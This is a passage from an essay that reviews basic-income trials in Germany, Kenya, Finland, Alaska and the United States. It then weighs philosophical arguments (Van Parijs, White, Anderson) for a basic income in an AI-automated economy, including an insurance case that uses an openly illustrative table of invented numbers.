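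Disappointment could also have widened the German gap. More than two million people answered a public call to take part, so those placed in the control group knew what they had missed. Vivalt and colleagues describe less public recruitment in the United States, mostly by letters that offered "$50 or more" a month. However, the German control group's score fell by only 0.07, about a fifth of the gap, and recipients' scores rose. The personal freedom explanation is plausible, but the two trials differ in so many ways that only a new experiment could test it.

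In Finland's experiment, the government instead replaced the basic unemployment benefit with a payment of about the same size, which people could keep if they found a job. Recipients had little extra money while they were out of work, but more reason to take a job. Even so, a study cited by Bernhard and colleagues found no effect on employment. Recipients reported more satisfaction with life than the control group, but fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

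### Places that pay everyone

The charity GiveDirectly set up three schemes in rural Kenya. Some villages got $22.50 a month for each adult for 12 years, some got the same for two years, and some got $500 as a lump sum. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* reports a sample of 14,474 households in 295 villages, including villages that got nothing.

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, surveyed the villages after about two years, when all three groups had received similar sums. (Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.) People receiving the 12-year payments worked as much as before, but many moved from wage labour on farms to businesses of their own. The number of businesses outside farming rose by a quarter, and their net revenues nearly doubled, mostly in shops. Farm and construction wages went up.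 Households consumed 5 per cent more, and almost all of the increase was food. Fewer people reported depression.

The two-year payments did much less for business than the single payment or the 12-year scheme, although people had received just as much money. The single payment did at least as much as the 12-year scheme. A shopkeeper has to buy stock before selling anything, and $500 pays for it at once. People who expect ten more years of income can also risk their savings on a shop, while those whose payments are about to stop need to hold on to them. The single payment did less for mental health, perhaps because its recipients had taken the same risks with no further income to fall back on. When the pandemic came, recipients lost the income gains from their new businesses, although the payments still eased hunger and depression a little.

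Poverty probably explains much of the difference from the United States. Many Kenyan villagers had the time to run a business but not the money to start one, so cash made their work more productive. Most employed Americans in the OpenResearch trial already had equipment from their employers, and the payments mainly let them get by while working fewer hours.

According to Bernhard and colleagues, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. One possible reason is that residents spend the money locally and so create jobs for each other, an effect that a trial paying a few scattered people can't measure. Corinth and Mayhew cite another study of the dividend that found a modest fall in work. The dividend comes to only about $134 a month, so it is weak evidence of what a $1,000 payment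 would do.

### Taxes, prices and permanent payments

No trial has combined payments to everyone with the taxes needed to fund them. Donors paid for the cash in Kenya and Germany, and oil revenue pays for it in Alaska. Under the 50 per cent tax in Widerquist's costing, a worker would keep at most half of each extra dollar. The trials imposed no new tax, so they did not test one of the main reasons people might work less.

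The 107 Germans were also too few to affect their country's wages or rents. If millions of people cut their hours, employers might have to raise pay. Landlords might charge more if they knew that every tenant had another $1,000 a month. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices near the Kenyan villages, but their estimate is too rough to rule one out. Villagers' estimates of their land's value rose by more than the money they had received, partly because of new buildings and other improvements, and probably partly because they believed the same land would now sell for more. If land prices rose in a rich city, tenants would have to spend some of their basic income on higher rent.

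It is also hard to know how people would behave if the payments never stopped. The Americans in the OpenResearch trial knew the end date, and the organisers reminded them of it in the final year. Spread over a working life of 40 years, their $36,000 amounts to $900 a year, while a permanent payment would be $12,000 a year. If people plan over their whole lives, a permanent payment should reduce work much more than the trial did. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study of American lottery winners, who earned 52 cents less for every dollar of unearned income. Individual recipients in the OpenResearch trial earned about 16 cents less per dollar.

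Those recipients didn't behave as if they were planning over a lifetime, though. They used nearly all the money each month to spend more or work less, so for many of them a permanent payment might change less than the theory predicts. Lottery winners are a poor comparison because they tend to be richer than the people in these trials. Slower effects are harder to guess. Teenagers who expected a payment for life might choose different training, and leaving work might become more acceptable once many neighbours had done it. A three-year trial with 1,000 recipients spread across two states couldn't produce either effect.

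### How far the results carry over to an AI economy

Corinth and Mayhew doubt that the results would apply once AI had transformed the labour market. A four-point fall in employment matters today because the country loses output and tax revenue. It would matter much less if machines did most of the work and the government taxed their owners. People would then need to know what happens when someone has regular cash and no prospect of a job, and nobody in these trials was in that position.

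In the randomised American pilots, the cash came on top of other income and raised it by about 40 per cent on average. In an economy with few jobs, the cash would have to replace that income. At the American average wage of $38.10 an hour, $12,000 is about 15 per cent of a year's full-time pay. A family that lost its wages and received this much for each adult would be far poorer than before, so we can learn little about how that family would feel from the gains in wellbeing that came with extra money.

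Nearly all the German recipients kept their jobs, and Bohmann and colleagues think that this helped, because work gives people a routine, company and status. If they are right, the same money might do less for people with no work. But being jobless might be easier where most people are jobless, and the German data can't show which effect would be stronger.

The Kenyan businesses grew because their neighbours had more to spend and few shops nearby to spend it in. This could happen again in poor countries that adopt AI slowly. In a rich country where machines made and delivered most goods cheaply, a new shopkeeper would find it much harder to compete.

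The trials are better evidence of how people use regular cash than of how they would live without jobs. Kenyans bought more food and expanded their businesses, Germans saved, and Americans spent most of the money on everyday goods and services. These findings are evidence against the fear that people would waste a basic income, with or without AI. To learn more about life without jobs, researchers could choose a town that has just lost its main employer, replace most of the workers' former pay for ten years or more, and compare them with workers from a similar town.

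## Whether freedom from labour justifies a basic income

The trials measured what people did with regular cash, but they couldn't show whether anyone owes people that cash. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that nobody owes it to someone who could work and chooses not to. *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (2023) traces the best-known debate on the subject to a 1988 footnote in which Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must support themselves and have no claim on public funds. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs replied in 1991 with the paper "Why Surfers Should Be Fed" and in 1995 with the book *Real Freedom for All*.

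"Freedom from labour" can mean that people should be free to refuse work, or that machines will leave them without work. Van Parijs defends the freedom to refuse. He was writing about the rich countries of his own time, so his argument doesn't depend on AI.

### A share of what nobody earned

Van Parijs argues that people are really free only if they have both the legal right and the means to do what they might want to do. He thinks a just society gives as much of this freedom as possible to those who have least. According to *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), a review of his book, he believes the surest way to do this is to pay everyone the highest unconditional income a country can sustain.

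The political theorist Stuart White sets out the core of the argument in a paper that Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues (2013) reprint in their anthology *Basic Income*:

1. Everyone should have an equal opportunity to pursue their own idea of a good life.
2. Among people of equal ability, this means an equal share of external wealth, such as land.
3. One way to give people that share is an unconditional income of the same value.
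4. In some rich countries, this income would roughly cover basic needs.
5. Those countries therefore owe every citizen an unconditional income at or near that level.

Van Parijs explains the third step with two equally talented people. Crazy wants a high income and will work hard for it, while Lazy prefers free time. They start with equal plots of land. Suppose each plot would rent for $5,000 a year and Crazy farms both. She owes $10,000 in rent, and each of them receives half. Lazy then lives on the rent from his own plot and takes nothing that Crazy's work produced.

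The fourth step is the hardest to defend. Van Parijs put all gifts and inheritances at 10 to 15 per cent of national income. Paying every American $12,000 would cost 12.9 per cent of GDP, so even a 100 per cent tax on gifts and inheritances might not raise enough, and a heavy tax would discourage saving. Van Parijs concedes that land and inheritance alone would pay for very little.

Van Parijs makes up the difference by treating good jobs as wealth too. Firms often pay more than they need to fill a post, because better-paid staff work harder or because replacing them is expensive. If someone earns $50,000 for a job that an equally able person would do for $40,000, the extra $10,000 comes from holding the job, and economists call it an employment rent. Van Parijs would share these rents among everyone, but since nobody can measure each one, he would tax wages in general. In his view, people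 with attractive jobs, himself included, take more than their share, and surfers do not.

### The duty to do one's bit

*Who Exploits Who* (2024) quotes the usual objection from the philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote in 1986 that "it is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labor of others". White gives a more careful version:

1. People who willingly enjoy the benefits of economic cooperation owe a contribution in return, if they are able to make one.
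2. A basic income large enough to live on comes mostly from economic cooperation.
3. Some able people would take it and contribute nothing.
4. They would be exploiting the people who do contribute, so the payment is unjust.

In White's view, people can meet their duty to contribute even if they give less than they receive. A low-paid cleaner who works a reasonable number of hours has met it, and disabled people owe less or nothing.

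White then applies this principle to each source of Van Parijs's income. Nobody made the land, so people can take an equal share of its value without exploiting anyone. Jobs and newly made wealth exist only because people cooperate, so the exploitation objection holds there. White makes an exception for inherited machines, which he treats as morally much like land. Suppose five people work together on an island for ten years and die, and five newcomers then find the machines they built. A newcomer who takes a fifth of the machines' value and goes surfing isn't living off the work of the other four.

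Karl Widerquist objects in *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income* that societies don't apply the duty to work to everyone. People who own enough property never have to choose between working and starving, and an unconditional income would extend that privilege to the rest. This is a good reply to politicians who demand work only from the poor, but someone who believed in the duty could instead call for higher taxes on idle heirs. *Who Exploits Who* adds that a work requirement can itself cause exploitation. For example, someone without land who has to work on a landowner's terms may be worse off than if the landowner didn't exist.

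White has since moved closer to Van Parijs. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income*, he finds that three replies, one of them about inherited assets, together make a powerful answer to the objection. He still thinks there might be other reasons of justice to attach conditions to a basic income.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson raises two further objections in the anthology, and neither depends on whether recipients work. She thinks people owe each other particular freedoms, such as health and education, before the freedom to surf. She also points out that the same amount of cash gives some people less freedom than others, because a disabled person or someone caring for a relative needs more money to do the same things. Both objections are reasons to fund public services and disability benefits before a basic income, however rich the country.

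### When nobody's labour pays for it

Elster's objection depends on the assumption that recipients live off other people's labour. That is largely true today, since workers earn 53 per cent of the output of American business. If their share fell to 10 per cent, a government could pay for a basic income by taxing capital and take nothing from anyone's wages, so any complaint would have to come from the owners of the machines.

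Owners could say that they, or people they paid, built the machines. White's island raises the question of how much of the machines they inherited. Chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so living people made nearly all the hardware in use. The mathematics, the programming methods and much of the writing that AI learns from are older, and many of their authors are dead. Once machines build the next machines without human help, it is hard to say that any living person has earned the output. Automation thus strengthens the part of Van Parijs's argument about inherited wealth, which he thought too small to matter, and weakens the part about jobs, because employment rents disappear along with well-paid jobs.

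Alex Bores, the New York politician who proposed the AI Dividend, applies the duty of reciprocity to AI companies rather than to recipients. He told Semafor that the companies are getting rich from "our data, our ideas, our work", so the gains should flow back to the public. If he is right, the payment compensates people for what they have already contributed. But this argument supports paying people according to their contribution, so a novelist, who contributed far more text, would get more than a young child. It also gives foreigners a claim, because the models learned from their writing too.

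Lister (2020), in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, treats reciprocity as a limit on our other duties as well as a duty in itself. In one version of this idea, we owe support only to people who would support us if they could. In an economy without jobs, someone could meet that condition just by being willing to contribute. Officials would have no way to tell who was willing, and making people apply for jobs that don't exist would serve no purpose.

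Some necessary work would probably remain. In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect machines to take over physical care, such as cleaning and feeding, but not emotional care. A lonely old man wants someone to care about his stories, and they doubt that a machine can. If some people did this work while others surfed, White's objection would still apply to the surfers. Birnbaum's *Should surfers be ostracized?* (2011) discusses a general form of the problem, in which a basic income is affordable only because some people choose to do necessary tasks that everyone dislikes equally.

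Better pay for care work would solve part of the problem. Widerquist expects a basic income to raise wages, and people who can afford to turn down a care job will have to be paid more to take it. Higher wages wouldn't help someone looking after a parent at home, who would get the same basic income as a neighbour with no one to look after. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns want people to share this work equally, which a basic income alone wouldn't achieve.

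The reciprocity objection therefore gets weaker as machines take over more of the work. With American unemployment at 4 per cent, it has weakened little so far.

### Freedom from work or freedom from need

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog name four goods that people get from work besides pay: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a group of equals, and winning recognition. A job can provide some of these without the others. A gravedigger, for example, may know that her work matters but have no colleagues and little praise. They argue that justice requires a fair distribution of these goods at work, mainly because most people have to spend so much of their time there. A basic income would weaken that argument, because people could afford to leave a bad job or look for the same goods elsewhere.

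Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think people could find income, excellence, community and meaning outside work, provided that something like a basic income replaced their pay. They tie only social contribution to work, because they define work as doing what others need. Playing golf with a sad friend is kind, but society doesn't depend on it as it depends on raising children. They also argue that contribution would matter less if people no longer needed each other's labour. This may be true of people who grow up in such a world, but it is little comfort to a nurse or an engineer who has built a life around being needed, and the first generation without work would consist largely of such people.

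The philosopher John Danaher is more enthusiastic. He objects to paid work, not to effort in general, as he explains in a piece for IEET, a technology ethics institute. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he imagines people devoting themselves to games, meaning any challenges taken on for their own sake. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a harder case, in which machines do everything better, including the things people now do for themselves. Exercise would be pointless if a pill kept you fit, and much of parenting might be too if a robot did it better. Bostrom thinks people could still set themselves goals that only their own effort can meet, such as climbing a mountain without using the cable car.

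In the trials, most people kept working, and the American participants cut their hours by only one or two a week. This suggests that many people want freedom from need and bad jobs more than freedom from all work. Two other policies might suit them better than a basic income.

One option is a shorter working week. If machines did half the work, everyone could work 20 hours instead of half the people working 40. Weekly pay would stay the same only if hourly pay doubled. That could happen in the middle stages of automation, when the remaining human work becomes more valuable, but not after wages have collapsed.

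The other is a job guarantee, under which the government offers a job at a fixed wage to anyone who wants one. It would satisfy White, cost nothing for people who didn't apply, and give people colleagues and a routine. But the work has to be useful. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns remark that if robots could build every house that people needed, building one by hand would be a game. A job guarantee would then be a basic income that people had to do unnecessary work to receive, except in care, where there might be plenty of useful work to do.

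### What the singularity adds

*AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security* (Mureithi, 2026) distinguishes a basic income that compensates people for jobs lost to AI from one that gives everyone a share of the wealth AI creates.

Van Parijs's premises imply that people already have a right to a basic income. A singularity would make that income larger and easier to defend, but anyone who takes this position should be prepared to defend it even if AI achieves less than expected.

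Someone who accepts White's original objection might think a basic income is justified only if people can no longer live on wages. The case then depends on the earlier steps in the argument, above all on machines replacing nearly all human work. Fast growth wouldn't be enough, because wages could grow with it. Present forecasts for Germany fall far short of this. Mureithi reports that the head of the country's employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, under 2 per cent of the total, and to create about as many. Retraining and unemployment benefits are a more natural response to that than a payment to everyone.

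The third position is that a basic income is **justified as insurance**, because nobody knows whether wages will fail and preparing afterwards could be too late. Bores takes this view, as does Kirsten Herrmann of the German association Mein Grundeinkommen, who told reporters that people need a secure income before a crisis in the labour market.

### The case for insurance

The table compares three policies. It shows the loss in each case as a percentage of one year's GDP, using numbers invented to illustrate the argument.

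| | Wages collapse within ten years | Wages hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a full basic income now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, and pass a law after a collapse | 50 | 0 |
| Pass a law now that starts payments on a trigger | 12.5 | 1 |

Paying now loses 10 because higher taxes and shorter hours are assumed to cost 1 per cent of output a year for ten years. The payments only move money between people, so they aren't a loss. Waiting loses 50 because Congress takes two years to act, and each year of hardship counts as 25. The trigger law starts payments after six months and may occasionally start them by mistake.

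With these numbers, paying now is better than waiting if the chance of a collapse is above 20 per cent. The trigger law is better than either if the chance is between about 3 and 78 per cent. If hardship were half as bad, the trigger law would still be better than waiting if the chance were above about 5 per cent. So a person can think a collapse unlikely and still want the law, just as homeowners insure against fires they don't expect. This is a fair answer to Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, who calls mass unemployment from a singularity speculative.

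The table overstates the benefit of paying now, because it is based on payments large enough to prevent hardship. But $12,000 a year is only a small part of a full-time wage, so the government would still have to raise the payment quickly after a collapse. The main advantage of starting early would be having a working system that can reach everyone.

Losses from AI would also be more widespread than losses from fire. A fire insurer uses premiums from many homeowners to pay the few whose houses burn, but a wage collapse would hit nearly all workers at once, while the owners of AI gained. The law would therefore need to tax those gains from the time the payments start. Owners have more reason to agree to this beforehand, when they don't know whether their own company will be among the winners.

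Choosing the trigger is hard because the unemployment rate can miss a decline in work. A better test might be whether output is at a record high while the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work is at least three percentage points below its last peak. A recession alone wouldn't meet this test, because output falls. But the United States would have met it in 2011 and again in mid-2021, when output had recovered from a slump and employment had not, and AI caused neither gap. Payments then would still have reached many people who needed them, so the mistake might not have been serious, but taxpayers would have funded a programme they had been told was for work lost to AI.

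### Whether people could keep it

An income gives people less freedom if someone else can stop it, and people whose work nobody needs can't defend it by going on strike. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less, and many of them have been undemocratic and have spent little on most of their people. If AI produced nearly all of a country's income, its rulers could be in the same position.

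Trammell and Ho suggest that industry helped democracy to spread by gathering workers in cities and requiring them to read, which made it easier for them to organise. But they also explain how payments could continue even if workers lost that power. Each rich person pays tax today partly because the others fund courts that would punish evasion, and such an arrangement could last indefinitely even if nobody needed the recipients' labour. Their comparison with today's support for elderly people is weaker than it looks, because workers who support pensions expect to grow old themselves, while few owners of AI would expect to need a basic income.

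Ownership might protect people's income better than a tax. Trammell and Ho point out that a public fund or an individual shareholder keeps receiving dividends wherever a company moves, while a government may lose tax revenue if the company leaves. But a fund isn't enough if politicians control what it pays out. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's fund but not the yearly dividend, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money to help close a budget gap. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take, though a government strong enough to ignore its voters could take those too.

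Norway is a more hopeful example. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the revenue. The order of events may be what matters, and if so, people should secure their claim while employers still need them. In that case the table understates the risk of waiting, because a law that Congress could pass today might be impossible to pass after a collapse. It also overstates the safety of the trigger law, which a later Congress could repeal before it had any recipients to defend it. A small dividend now, backed by shares and with a rule for raising it if wages fall, would cost more than the trigger alone but would give every voter a reason to protect it.
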